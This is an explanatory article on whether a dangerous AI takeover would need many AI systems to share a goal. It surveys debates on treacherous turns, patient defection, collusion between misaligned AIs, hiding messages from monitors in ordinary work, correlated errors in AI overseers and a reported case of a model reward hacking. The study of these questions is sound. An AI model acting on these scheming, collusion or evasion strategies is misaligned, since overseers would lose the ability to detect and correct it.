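# Would a dangerous AI takeover attempt need many AI systems to share a goal?

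## What the dispute is about

An AI takeover would be a lasting loss of human control to AI systems whose aims people would reject. Researchers who take the possibility seriously disagree about how it would happen, and in particular about whether many systems would have to share a goal. Two imagined cases illustrate the disagreement. In one, a thousand AI systems work in banks, laboratories and government offices, and each occasionally cheats, steals or sabotages for its own reasons. In the other, the thousand systems do their jobs well, but they all share the goal of a world run by AI systems and are waiting for the same moment to act.

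People would tend to discover a problem much sooner in the first population than in the second. Suppose that each of the thousand systems in the first case has a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of doing something bad that its owners notice, independently of the others. The chance of at least one discovery is then 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%, on a given day, and about 99.9% over a week. In the second case, the thousand systems in effect make a single decision, so years could pass without incident unless one of them slips. These numbers are invented, but the contrast would hold for almost any others, because small independent risks add up across many systems, which doesn't happen when the systems share a plan to wait.

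EleutherAI, a research group that builds and studies open AI models, describes much the same split in its explainer *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?* Some people expect to see problems and fix them as they arise, while others expect the important ones to stay hidden until people have lost control.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of the waiting thousand tend to conflate three claims. The shared-goal claim is that a takeover attempt is dangerous only if many systems share a goal, meaning that they want the same outcome and do not care which of them brings it about. The silence claim is that systems with such a goal would avoid lesser misbehaviour, so the only visible sign, other than a successful takeover, would be a failed bid for power. The rarity claim is that even failed bids would be rare.

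Someone can hold any one of these claims and doubt the others. The shared-goal claim is about how much force a takeover needs. A person might reject it because a single well-placed system could do enough damage alone, or because systems with different goals could strike a bargain, and might still expect silence beforehand. Silence is a matter of conduct, and a system with no allies has the same reason as a group to keep its record clean. But if a thousand systems have different goals, the least patient can act early and expose the rest, whereas a shared goal removes some of the reasons to act first. The rarity claim depends on judgement, because systems that share a goal and behave perfectly beforehand could still choose the wrong time to act.

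Which of the claims are true affects how much warning people would get. If AI systems don't commit lesser acts such as theft or sabotage before attempting a takeover, and failed takeover attempts are common, the first clear sign of danger is an attempt that people survive. If there are no lesser acts and failed attempts are rare, there may be no warning at all. If lesser acts do come first, it hardly matters for detection that failed attempts are rare, because people will have seen thefts and sabotage well before any takeover attempt.

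### Takeover attempts, misalignment, scheming and instances

A takeover attempt, or bid, is an action by one or more AI systems meant to take lasting control away from humans, whether or not it succeeds. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano uses "takeover" as shorthand for total human disempowerment. An attempt may fall far short of that outcome. If people gradually handed over decisions until they made none that mattered, they would lose control without a takeover attempt.

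A system is misaligned if it pursues aims that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* presents a mathematical model of whether AI systems that help to produce other AI systems remain under oversight. It avoids the word "misaligned" because writers have used it in so many senses, and instead calls an action "uncooperative" if a sufficiently mature audit, done later with better tools, would flag it. The paper counts uncooperative behaviour task by task, because a model that acts uncooperatively 5% of the time can't be labelled simply cooperative or uncooperative.

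This is a useful corrective to the picture of an AI system as simply loyal or disloyal, but a system that has done nothing wrong yet because it is waiting for a good opportunity is an awkward case. A companion essay, *Can we build an early warning system for loss of control*, treats watching for such an opportunity as itself uncooperative. That seems right in principle but hard to apply, because auditors would have to detect the system's intention before the system acted on it.

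The dispute about takeover concerns scheming in the narrow sense of hiding misaligned aims from developers in order to gain power later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* defines scheming more broadly, as covertly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned. Under the broader definition, an agent that skims money from an account and alters the ledger to hide the theft is scheming, even if money is its only goal.

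An instance is one running copy of a model. Thousands of instances can run at once from the same weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so "a thousand AI systems" might mean a thousand different models or a thousand instances of one model.

### How alarming a warning shot must be

A warning shot is a harmful or alarming event, short of catastrophe, that shows people the danger. Authors differ on how much harm it must do and how many people it must convince, and much of the dispute stems from these differences.

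Kokotajlo (2020), in *What are the most plausible "AI Safety warning shot" scenarios?*, asked about events that would make a substantial fraction of the people who matter, including governments and AI researchers, substantially more worried about existential risk from AI. By "substantial" he meant that more than half of those who were sceptical or dismissive at the time would change their minds. His example was an AI about as smart as a very smart politician that escapes, tries to take over the world and gets as far as North Korea before being stopped. He did not find such events very plausible, because he saw only a narrow band of ability between systems too stupid to do frightening damage and systems too smart to fail, and he thought a system inside that band would probably realise its position and wait. This is the rarity claim, which he made without mentioning how many systems share a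 goal.

One reply to Kokotajlo objected that his standard for a warning shot was too high, since COVID-19 would probably not meet it as a warning about pandemics that threaten human survival. Under a more ordinary standard, the commenter argued, many events would count, such as AI employees embezzling funds, AI assistants threatening and manipulating their users, or AI soldiers deserting. The range of ability at which an AI could cause a warning shot also looks much wider if it only has to kill many people, or merely scare them, rather than conquer a country. The commenter also doubted the "total unity of AI motivations" that Kokotajlo seemed to be imagining, in which the only frightening thing anyone sees is a failed takeover attempt.

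Kokotajlo answered that he had assumed only that sceptics would dismiss an embezzlement as an isolated case, not that all the systems wanted to take over the world. He also conceded that his definition had been unfair in looking for single events, since a series of minor ones might convince most sceptics just as well and was much more likely. So the dispute was largely about what it takes to change people's minds, although it appeared to be about whether AI systems would share a goal.

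Other definitions require even less. *Preparing for a warning shot* requires only a public display of misalignment that is not existential, with no minimum level of harm or persuasion. In the discussion of Evan Hubinger's *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, one participant thought that someone would have to die or that the event would have to cost millions of dollars. Another accepted a deceptive model that developers caught during training, provided that it could bring experts to agree. That participant also counted a program that had exploited a badly chosen reward in a boat-racing game as a minor warning shot. A forecast of "no warning shots" can therefore be reasonable under one of these definitions and already false under another.

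### Independent, patient and treacherous failure

In an independent failure, an AI system misbehaves when it gets the chance, regardless of what other systems do. For example, a bookkeeping agent might find an account that nobody is watching and empty it. The agent would have no larger plan, and it would do the same if no other AI systems existed.

In a patient failure, a system that would seize power waits until its chance of success is good enough. It may still misbehave in small ways. In an example from the discussion of *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios*, an AI deceives a chief executive into handing over money and uses it to build a copy of itself in North Korea, where the executive cannot shut it down. The AI is delaying its bid for power and improving its odds, but the company has lost its money and has every reason to ask where it went.

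Treacherous failure is harder to see coming. The system behaves well in everything, even small matters, to gain trust, and turns against people once it can win. Scott Alexander (2023), in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, imagines developers who train an AI to make cake. Through a quirk of training, it actually wants a certain arrangement of sugar and fat molecules. Cake satisfies this goal 94%, and some useless crystal satisfies it 99.9%. The AI knows that people would retrain it or turn it off if it started making crystals, so it makes cake.

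Alexander compares the AI system to an American who wants only for the Soviet Union to win. If he is smart, he pretends to be a patriot, spends years getting into the CIA and waits for a chance to pass on information, rather than calling for surrender in public or setting off a homemade bomb at the nearest base. Alexander acknowledges that few human sympathisers manage this, because most people lie badly, grow fond of their friends and want an ordinary life. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether an AI system would have similar weaknesses.

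The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this idea the "treacherous turn" in *Superintelligence* (2014). It describes a scenario in which an AI cooperates while it is weak, then strikes without warning once it is strong enough to prevail. As long as people can switch a system off, behaving well is its best policy whether it is friendly or unfriendly. Even a long record of good behaviour is therefore weak evidence that a system is friendly. The argument needs only one AI system, which is one reason to separate the claim that an AI would strike without warning from the claim about shared goals.

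Patience concerns when a system acts, and treachery concerns how it appears until then. A system can be patient about seizing power but careless about small thefts, which may expose it. A system that is treacherous in this sense must also be patient, because it is waiting for a moment when it can win.

*Can we build an early warning system for loss of control* describes a mixed case, "patient defection", in which AI systems do almost nothing wrong but look for chances to increase their own power where the gains are large and detection is unlikely. Suppose such a system sabotages one piece of research in fifty. An auditor who examined ten pieces at random and could always recognise sabotage would find some only about 18% of the time. The misbehaviour starts long before any bid for power, so the system is not treacherous in the strict sense, but the difference may matter little to an auditor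 with a small sample.

### Who stands where

Hubinger expects the AI systems in use to be about as aligned or misaligned as one another, and expects misaligned ones to be able to turn against humans at the same time. Christiano's talk also treats takeover as many systems failing at once. Alexander thinks that systems with odd and differing aims might find humans better partners than each other, though he takes the worry about sleeper agents seriously. EleutherAI groups all uncooperative behaviour together for simplicity and leaves open whether the systems behind it would ever act as a team. *Preparing for a warning shot* argues that the old assumption that there would be no warning looks weaker given what people have since learned about how AI develops. More recently, the computer scientist Boaz Barak and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt have debated when a misaligned system would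 act rather than wait, and the incidents of 2026 have provided real examples of groups of AI agents to discuss.

The commenter who answered Kokotajlo in 2020 held a view that does not fit neatly on either side. The commenter expected many independent failures at first, which developers would gradually eliminate because nobody can sell an AI that embezzles. The remaining failures would be the ones developers could not see, from AIs that were both patient and treacherous. Both of the opening cases could then occur, first the thefts and later the silence, but the thefts would serve as a warning about the silence only if people were willing to generalise from them.

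## Whether many AI systems would have the same goal

The thousand waiting systems in the opening example all have the goal of a world run by AI systems, regardless of which system brings it about. Arguments that many systems would share such a goal usually start from weaker similarities, such as running on the same weights or being trained in similar ways. Inferring a shared goal from these similarities takes several steps, any of which can fail.

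### From identical weights to a shared goal

Two instances of one model can behave differently even though they have the same weights. They would respond identically to identical input, apart from any deliberate randomness in how they choose words, but they rarely get identical input. One instance might read a bank's emails all day while another reads a hospital's, and what a model has just read affects what it does next.

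AI systems trained by the same method may still have different goals. Two companies can both train a model to predict text and then reward it for answers that people like, but end up with different models because they used different text and asked different people.

Models can also have the same flaw without having the same goal. Suppose a popular training method produces models that flatter whoever they work for, and two of these models advise opposite sides in a lawsuit. Each aims to please its own client and tells that client the case is strong. If both clients turn down a sensible settlement as a result, the models' failures are correlated, even though their aims are opposed and they may not know of each other.

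Two exact copies of an AI system can have identically worded goals and still want different outcomes. Suppose that copies A and B each want "my reward", a number that a program records separately for each copy. They find a way to seize their data centre, but only one of them can try it, because two attempts at once would alert the staff. A would have a 30% chance of success and B a 70% chance. The winner would set its own reward to the maximum and leave the other's alone. If the maximum is worth 1 to a copy and the present situation is worth 0, A expects 0.3 from trying and 0 from letting B try, so it would rather try, even though B is more likely to succeed. If A cannot try and the company offers any reward for exposing a plot, A does best by reporting B.

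If both copies instead have a goal that doesn't mention them, such as that the world should contain as much as possible of the useless crystal in Alexander's cake example, then B's attempt is worth 0.7 to both copies and A's only 0.3. A therefore stands aside, and neither gains by informing on the other. They don't need to promise each other anything, because they already want the same outcome. Selfish copies might still agree that B will raise A's reward as well, but then A has to trust B to do so.

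The example leaves open what a model would count as "me". If it counted only the running instance, instances with identical weights could have competing goals. If it counted every instance with its weights, a thousand instances would share a goal, but another company's model with the same kind of training would still be a competitor. Two models with quite different designs could also share a goal, if both wanted AI systems to run the world and neither cared whose systems they were.

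### Hubinger's argument

Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Homogeneity vs heterogeneity in AI takeoff scenarios* (2020) that we should expect advanced AI systems to be similar. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so a developer with enough to train one can run many copies. Suppose training occupies 10,000 chips for 100 days and each copy runs on one chip. The developer can then run 10,000 copies the day after training ends. Building a new system for each use would mean repeating that training, so Hubinger expects developers to adapt the system they have through fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training for a particular purpose.

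Everyone else faces the same costs, so most organisations would find it far cheaper to buy or license the leader's system than to train a competitor. Some would train their own anyway, such as a government that doesn't want its security to depend on another country's AI. Hubinger expects even these to copy the leader closely, because a failed training run would be so expensive that a proven method is the safest choice. Smaller and more reckless developers could eventually match the first advanced system, but he thinks they probably wouldn't threaten human survival, because the leaders would be so far ahead by then.

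The argument also applies to later generations of AI. Developers will use each generation to help build the next, either by giving it research to do or by fine-tuning it into its successor. If the first generation is reasonably competent at alignment work, Hubinger expects the second to have similar alignment properties. When developers don't rely on AI help, they will still tend to reuse their earlier methods.

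None of this requires a single AI system or a sudden jump in ability. Hubinger thinks it is quite plausible that many organisations will develop AI slowly and in parallel but still end up with systems that have basically the same structure and alignment.

He concludes that aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side. Suppose there are ten leading models, each with a 10% chance of being misaligned. If the chances are independent, the probability that at least one model is misaligned is about 65%, and the probability that all ten are is one in ten billion. If the models are so similar that a single common cause settles all ten cases, both probabilities are 10%. Similarity therefore lowers the chance of having any misaligned models, but greatly raises the chance that all of them are misaligned. In that case, there would be no aligned systems that might report or resist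 the others.

Hubinger also expects similar systems to find cooperation very easy. If all the misaligned systems have the same goals, they have little reason to act early out of fear of a rival or of being replaced by a system with other aims. They can wait for the best moment and act together. He therefore doubts that people would get a warning. It also follows that aligning the first advanced system is critical, because its successors would tend to have the same faults.

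### Alike in what respect

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that calling AI systems "homogeneous" means little without specifying what they have in common. He predicted that they would have similar algorithms but different fine-tuning data, because people would adapt them to different tasks. Hubinger's points about cost and copying support the prediction of similar algorithms, but they don't show that similar algorithms produce similar alignment, which Shah thought depends a good deal on fine-tuning. Shah still expected AI systems to end up similarly aligned, but only because people would put effort into aligning them.

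Another commenter on the post also predicted that AI systems would have similar learning algorithms but different trained models. The commenter thought fine-tuning could turn a system into more or less a different model, and doubted that the expense of training from scratch would deter everyone, since people who had seen it work once would want to do it again.

Hubinger answered that fine-tuning matters only until a system is general enough to do everything its users need. After that, a clever prompt or a little more training just selects a task the system can already do. Hubinger therefore expects a system with a hidden goal to keep that goal when it moves from bookkeeping to customer service. The goal would come from the training that made the system general, and all copies of the system share that training.

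Shah asked whether this was true of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI had released that year, and if not, what would change. Hubinger said that the systems he had in mind would be relatively coherent "mesa-optimizers", though he felt "pretty uncertain" about it. A mesa-optimizer is a model that has learned during training to look for ways of achieving an objective of its own, which may differ from the objective its developers trained it on. That objective can stay the same when the model's task changes. If a model is more like a bundle of habits, fine-tuning can change those habits individually, and its copies may have no underlying goal to share. Much of the disagreement is about which description will fit advanced AI.

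Shah also thought that the argument about easy cooperation would apply equally to humans, who are structurally very similar to each other and still fail to coordinate. He suggested that humans may be more alike than AI systems will be, since they share one design with slight variations and grow up in fairly similar environments, whereas GPT-3 and the protein-folding program AlphaFold learned in completely different ones. Even identical systems could come into conflict if they had indexical preferences, such as each wanting resources for itself. Hubinger accepted that AI systems would have some indexical preferences, at least where they faithfully served people who had them, but he still expected AI systems to be much more alike than humans.

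When Shah asked why misaligned goals in particular would be alike, Hubinger first pointed to copying. Copies of one system trivially have the same goal unless the goal is highly indexical, and he expected copies to cooperate pretty effectively even then. The case of copies A and B suggests that this exception deserves more attention than he gave it, because copies whose goal is "my reward" are rivals until they find a way to trust each other.

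Hubinger also thought that a deceptive generation of AI could steer the development of the next generation so that it had the same misaligned aims. This seems most likely for goals that don't refer to the system that has them. A system that wants crystals to exist gains from a successor with the same goal, but one that wants reward for itself gains nothing if its successor also wants reward for itself, and has created a competitor.

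Hubinger expected fine-tuning to leave most misaligned goals in place, even if the AI did nothing to interfere. He also expected that developers who started again from scratch with the same basic training process would usually get similar goals, because any such process favours some goals over others, such as simpler ones. That is plausible, but a simple goal is not necessarily a shared one. "Get my reward" is a very simple goal, and a training process that reliably produced it would create many systems with the same flaw but competing interests, since each would want its own reward.

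Shah and Hubinger also disagreed about whether the similarity between AI systems would last. Shah argued that if developers can find and correct faults in one generation of systems, people should be less confident that the next will be aligned or misaligned to the same degree. Hubinger replied that many organisations would probably copy what others had done even after it had proved unsafe.

### How often models make the same mistakes

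Researchers have since measured how alike different language models are, mostly by studying their errors, because any two good models will agree on the correct answers.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and 14,042 questions, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with about 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On the leaderboard of the AI company Hugging Face, with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the average was 42%, compared with about 13% at random.

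If models choose the same wrong answers more often than random guessing would predict, that is weak evidence that they are alike, since one wrong answer is often more tempting than the rest. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, and it attributes this partly to how attractive some wrong options were. Human students might well choose many of the same wrong options.

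Some pairs of models were more likely than others to give the same answer when both were wrong. On the Hugging Face data, Kim and colleagues estimated that having the same developer raised this agreement by about 7 percentage points, and having the same base architecture by about 8. More accurate models also had more errors in common, even when their developers and architectures differed. On Helm, a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated link between the two models.

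Hubinger expected most organisations to use the leading developer's system. The Hugging Face leaderboard hosted more than 2,000 models, so developers did keep making new ones. But that count can overstate the variety if many of the models behave almost identically.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy. Their score is

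κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that two models would pick the same option if each answered at random according to the probabilities it assigns to the options. Chance agreement is the agreement expected from two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models each answer four-option questions with 90% accuracy. They would agree by chance on about 81.3% of the questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 1/3). If they actually agree on 87%, their score is about 0.30. A score of 0 means they are no more alike than independent models, and the maximum is 1.

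Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy, and the difficulty of the questions explained little of the trend. The trend was stronger among models with extra training in following instructions. This fits Hubinger's view better than Shah's, but Shah was thinking of fine-tuning for particular jobs, whereas instruction training is much the same everywhere.

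The pattern extends to forecasts. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared predictions on 568 questions by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, models from three different companies. The errors of any two models had an average correlation of 0.77, and removing questions whose answers might have leaked into the training data made almost no difference. The paper gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters. However, forecasters' errors can also be correlated because the forecasters are equally ignorant. Two people who put every event at 50% will make identical errors, even if they have different views about the world.

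When AI systems make similar errors, the harm can look like collusion even if they never coordinated. Kim and colleagues simulated a labour market in which 20 firms each picked a language model at random to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, because the models made similar judgements. If the firms had chosen applicants independently, the figure would have been 0.75^20, or about 0.3%.

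The same problem affects AI systems that check each other's work. When Goel and colleagues had models grade other models' answers, the graders gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after accounting for accuracy. One grader from Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and one of Meta's Llama models right 67% of the time, although the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test, by 51% to 41%. An AI overseer could therefore overlook another system's faults without wanting to protect it. Adding more overseers may not help much. On the Colombian law test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

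### Whether models prefer the same things

Mistakes on tests are mainly evidence about what models know. Models' choices and stated preferences are better evidence about their goals, and the results on these are more mixed.

*Divergent Recommendations, Convergent Diagnoses* (2026) looked at which brands models from Anthropic and OpenAI recommended. The two companies' models tended to omit the same little-known brands, but the brands they recommended tended to differ. The paper suggests that they omit the same brands because they draw on the same web and similar training data, and recommend different brands because the companies train them differently in the later stages. If so, a common source can give models the same blind spots without giving them the same preferences, much as Shah expected.

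Some researchers have described language models as an "Artificial Hivemind" because their answers to open-ended requests look similar. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, re-examined the best-known example, in which models' answers to "Write a metaphor involving time" supposedly fall into two clusters, and found no such pattern. They also objected that the original researchers had compared the answers with answers to unrelated requests. Any answers to the same request would look alike by that standard. Some similarity remained under a stricter comparison, but changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

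The most direct evidence on values comes from *Utility Engineering* (2025), by Mazeika and colleagues, which treats a model's preferences between outcomes as evidence of an underlying scale of value. The usual statistical model for this gives each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If x is one unit better than y on average and the two variances add up to 1, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. A system with erratic preferences would fit any such scale badly. According to the summary in *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026), the fit improves as models get larger, which suggests that their preferences become more coherent.

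Mazeika and colleagues then compared the scales of different models by treating each as a list of numbers and measuring how closely the lists point in the same direction. More capable models had more similar lists, and models of similar ability varied less as ability rose, a pattern the researchers call "utility convergence". Of all the measurements, this one most strongly supports the idea that advanced systems will have similar aims.

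But the comparison doesn't distinguish a shared goal from an indexical one. Suppose a survey included the outcome "you receive the maximum reward" and two models both put it at the top. Their lists would match on that item, although each model would want the reward for itself. Survey answers also don't show what a model would pursue over months of work, or what risks it would take to get it. Companies also train their models to give acceptable answers, and a treacherous system would give those answers too, so agreement between models could mean that they are all well behaved or that some are pretending.

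A choice like the one facing copies A and B would be more revealing. Researchers could let an instance choose between a 30% chance of finishing a task itself and a 70% chance that another instance finishes it, with credit going only to the one that succeeds. An instance that chose to do the task itself would show an indexical preference. Choosing the other instance would be harder to interpret, because an obedient model would also do that if it was best for its users.

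### Common failures and changeable behaviour

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, considered the suggestion that many AI systems could keep each other in check, as people do. He replied that people vary enormously, whereas AI companies use broadly the same training and alignment techniques, which "may fail in a correlated way". He added that all systems might derive from a very small number of base models. These premises are close to Hubinger's, but Amodei draws the weaker conclusion that safeguards could fail everywhere at once, which doesn't require the systems to want the same outcome. The studies of errors make his warning more credible, though they don't measure failures of alignment.

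Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei gives reasons to doubt that a model has one fixed goal. He thinks models pick up a wide range of humanlike motivations, or "personas", from their training text, and that later training mostly selects among these. In one experiment, Anthropic told Claude not to cheat in training environments where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it must be a "bad person", and went on to behave destructively in other ways. Anthropic solved the problem by telling Claude to cheat whenever it could because this would help the company understand the environments. In another case, a test model became more misaligned after researchers altered it internally to make it believe nobody was evaluating it.

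These examples show that circumstances can change how a model behaves, sometimes drastically, but Amodei gives no rates. They don't show how much the goals of a thousand instances in different jobs would diverge. If the goals diverged widely, a misaligned instance could not safely assume that another instance still shared its goal after weeks of work in a hospital, so even suggesting a conspiracy would be risky. But a change in circumstances can also affect every instance at once. If a company gave all its copies the same badly chosen instruction, they could all start to misbehave at the same time.

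Amodei also observes that AI systems behave more coherently over long periods as they get more capable, because longer tasks require it. That could make each model's aims more stable, and so make copies of one model more dependable partners for each other. It would do less to unite models from different companies, and if each copy of a model wanted reward for itself, greater coherence would make the copies more determined rivals.

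## Whether AI systems with different goals would join forces

AI systems with different goals could still attempt a takeover together if each expected to gain. If such alliances are likely, then even a takeover that required a thousand systems wouldn't require them to share a goal. How likely these alliances are depends largely on each system's other options, including whether it could get a better deal from people.

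### What the cake-making robot could offer

In *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, Alexander describes a cake-making AI that secretly wants sugar crystals and a possible partner for it, a robot that supposedly makes steak but actually wants protein crystals. Neither has any use for what the other wants.

Alexander lists several options for the cake robot. It could keep making cake forever, since it likes cake a little, or ask people to pay it in sugar crystals. It could suggest to the steak robot that they defeat humanity together and turn half of the Earth into each kind of crystal. Or it could suggest to people that they defeat the steak robot together, then use half of the Earth for a human utopia and half for sugar crystals.

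His last two offers involve a more powerful AI that doesn't exist yet. The cake robot could poison people's cake to make them worse at fighting this future AI, and leave it a message asking for half of the Earth in return. Or it could help people prevent the future AI by showing them what went wrong with its own motivations, and ask them for $1 million to spend on sugar crystals.

Only two of these plans are directed against people, and both require the cake robot to trust another AI to hand over half a planet afterwards. The offer to defeat the steak robot requires just as much trust in people. The $1 million offer requires much less, because people could pay as soon as they had checked the explanation.

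Alexander doubts that the two robots have more reason to unite than today's communists and fascists have to take over the government together. He thinks both robots might prefer humans, with their muddled priorities and complicated economy, to another AI with a single goal. But communists and fascists each want to stop the other from winning, whereas the robots are indifferent to each other's crystals, so they could strike a bargain more easily than communists and fascists could.

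### Why they might side with each other

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about AI takeover, thinks that systems with different goals would find a way to cooperate if they all stood to gain, unless their goals were exact opposites or something equally exotic. He was replying to the engineer Eric Drexler, who thinks developers can make collusion unlikely by using diverse systems and restricting how they communicate. Yudkowsky imagines twenty systems that are much smarter than people and would all do better by cooperating than by betraying each other. He sees "a certain hubris" in expecting to get them to betray each other, because people might set up incentives for betrayal and find that the systems had thought of something else.

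A small example shows why opposite goals are the exception. Suppose people are about to shut down two AIs, but the AIs could overthrow them and toss a coin to decide which AI controls the world. If each AI values winning at 1 and every other outcome at 0, the coin toss is worth 0.5 to each and shutdown is worth 0, so both would rather rebel. If each AI instead values the other's victory at −1, because it wants the opposite, the toss is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, which is no better than being shut down. The sugar and protein robots are much closer to the first case.

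One commenter replied to Yudkowsky that people can join alliances too. If any two of three parties can defeat the third, the commenter argued, an AI has as much to gain from allying with people as with another AI. The commenter also expected any alliance between AIs to last only until one could overpower the other. Yudkowsky answered that very capable AIs could model each other's thinking well enough to know which of them would keep a bargain, but that people could not do this with AIs. If people did understand AIs that well, he added, they could negotiate with a single AI and would not need to set several against each other.

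According to Alexander, Yudkowsky especially worries that superintelligent systems would have better decision theories than humans, in the form of mathematical results that let them make and prove binding commitments to each other without discussing them. People would then have no messages to intercept and no way to join. Alexander agrees that this would be a very bad sign. But human geniuses can't bargain this way, so he expects AIs that can do good alignment research to arrive before AIs that can.

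The AI researcher Matthew Barnett doubts that decision theory is the main obstacle to coordination. He thinks the hard part is synchronising communication and effort without waste, and points to research on why organisations become less efficient as they grow. A company's departments can all want a merger to succeed and still order incompatible software. This objection seems stronger for a long campaign involving many systems than for a bargain between two or three, which might have little to organise.

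In *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs*, Thane Ruthenis argues that AIs with different goals would ally with each other. He considers developers who don't know whether their AIs are aligned and have them supervise each other, hoping that misaligned ones will betray one another. He thinks this would fail. Powerful groups that hate each other often exploit weaker groups together, he argues, because they can communicate with each other much more easily than the weaker groups can communicate with them.

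Ruthenis imagines a member of a pre-industrial tribe whose land two rival industrial nations want to colonise. This person offers to show one nation where to find resources and to lead the other into a trap, in return for protection and a share of the gains. The offer is sensible, and the first nation considers it. Before the next meeting with the tribe, the two nations meet several times about territory and trade. The first nation hints at the tribe's offer to gain an advantage in an argument, and the second becomes suspicious and makes a counter-offer that the tribe couldn't have matched even if it had been present. This can happen without any loyalty between the nations, as long as they have more chances to negotiate with each other than with the tribe.

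A commenter replied that colonial history went differently, with colonising nations fighting each other and rarely cooperating, while tribes took one side or the other. Ruthenis asked how often the colonised ended up better off as a result. The commenter conceded that they generally didn't, but said outcomes varied widely. The Cherokee fared much better than the Susquehannock or the Pequot, and the choice of ally seemed to matter.

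The history partly supports both of them. It supports Ruthenis's worry that the weaker side usually loses, even when it has rivals to play off against each other, but it counts against the idea that the stronger parties settle their differences first. This affects how much warning people would get, because AI systems fighting each other for control of a country would be much easier to notice than systems that had quietly agreed to share it.

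The same commenter criticized Ruthenis for assuming that every AI was misaligned. If some were partly aligned, the commenter argued, their shared concern for humans would make them natural allies. The misaligned systems might then form their own alliance out of necessity, like the Axis powers in the Second World War, and fall out if they won. Hubinger's argument casts more doubt on the friendly alliance than Ruthenis's does, because if aligned and misaligned systems are unlikely to exist side by side, there may be no partly aligned systems to form it.

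### Whether people would notice

Alexander thinks a revolt would be hard to organise in secret. Even if millions of superhuman AIs controlled different parts of the infrastructure, they would have to discuss it at great length, and people could notice and react. When people plot murder, the FBI usually intercepts their messages. Slave revolts have mostly failed too, and he says the few successes, such as Haiti's, mostly came after many other things had already gone wrong for the enslavers.

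Differences in goals make secrecy harder still, because they give systems a reason to inform on each other that systems with a shared goal would not have. Suppose, for illustration, that each system invited into a plot has a 5% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. A plot with 20 members would stay secret with probability 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 members, the probability would be about 0.6%.

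Ruthenis thinks that AIs could get around surveillance by hiding messages in ordinary work, for example through slight changes in phrasing or odd choices in code. People could reward another AI for detecting these messages, but the first message it found might contain a convincing argument for joining the plot.

One engineer replied to *A common sense argument for mutually misaligned AGIs* that developers can deny AI systems the memory they would need to negotiate. In this design, a system receives a request containing only the necessary information, answers it and forgets it. It might check the treatment plan of a patient in intensive care, and milliseconds later assess whether a building is structurally sound, without knowing who sent either request or whether anyone is watching. The engineer didn't claim the design was foolproof. The design suits short, separate tasks much better than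 a research project that takes weeks, for which a system has to remember what it has done. Companies would therefore have to give up some of the most valuable uses of AI to get the design's full benefit.

Alexander is less confident about a scenario in which a developer runs hundreds of millions of copies of an advanced AI that could communicate with each other inhumanly fast. He calls this scenario more concerning and says the copies would be harder to bargain with.

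Barnett replies that AIs' ability to coordinate will grow gradually. If AIs become slightly better at acting together each year, people should see power becoming more concentrated and can pull back before the harm is extreme. He expects people to hand over control when AIs are only modestly better than humans at coordinating. Our smarter descendants would then have to deal with the problem of AIs that coordinate flawlessly.

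People don't always act on dangers they can see, however. One commenter replying to Barnett cited climate change, which people have noticed for decades without doing enough about it, and research that makes viruses more dangerous, which remains legal despite a long record of laboratory leaks. Another asked how Barnett knew that our descendants would have any solution once AIs were in control. He didn't claim to know, but thought it was generally better to leave a problem to smarter, better-informed agents if it was neither imminent nor clearly inevitable. That is reasonable when the problem will still be fixable later, but this one may not be.

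Barnett also argues from how power is usually distributed. A few people, countries and companies have much more wealth, power or revenue than the rest, but a single one rarely has more than 80% of the total. He therefore thinks a unified AI agent is unlikely to be able to take over the world easily. A commenter suggested adding biological species to the list, presumably because humans dominate the others, so the answer seems to depend on which comparison is used. Barnett's figures also describe single actors, and an alliance can have much more power than any of its members. Ten AIs with 9% of the power each would have 90% between them, so the argument still depends on whether they could act together.

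He doubts that copies of one model would unite automatically, because fine-tuning could make them differ and they might have indexical goals, such as each copy wanting resources for itself. He gives more weight to the suggestion that AIs with little else in common might share a grievance, such as having no legal rights. He proposes giving them rights, which would address the grievance and give each AI something to lose in a revolt.

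### Whether trade is cheaper than war

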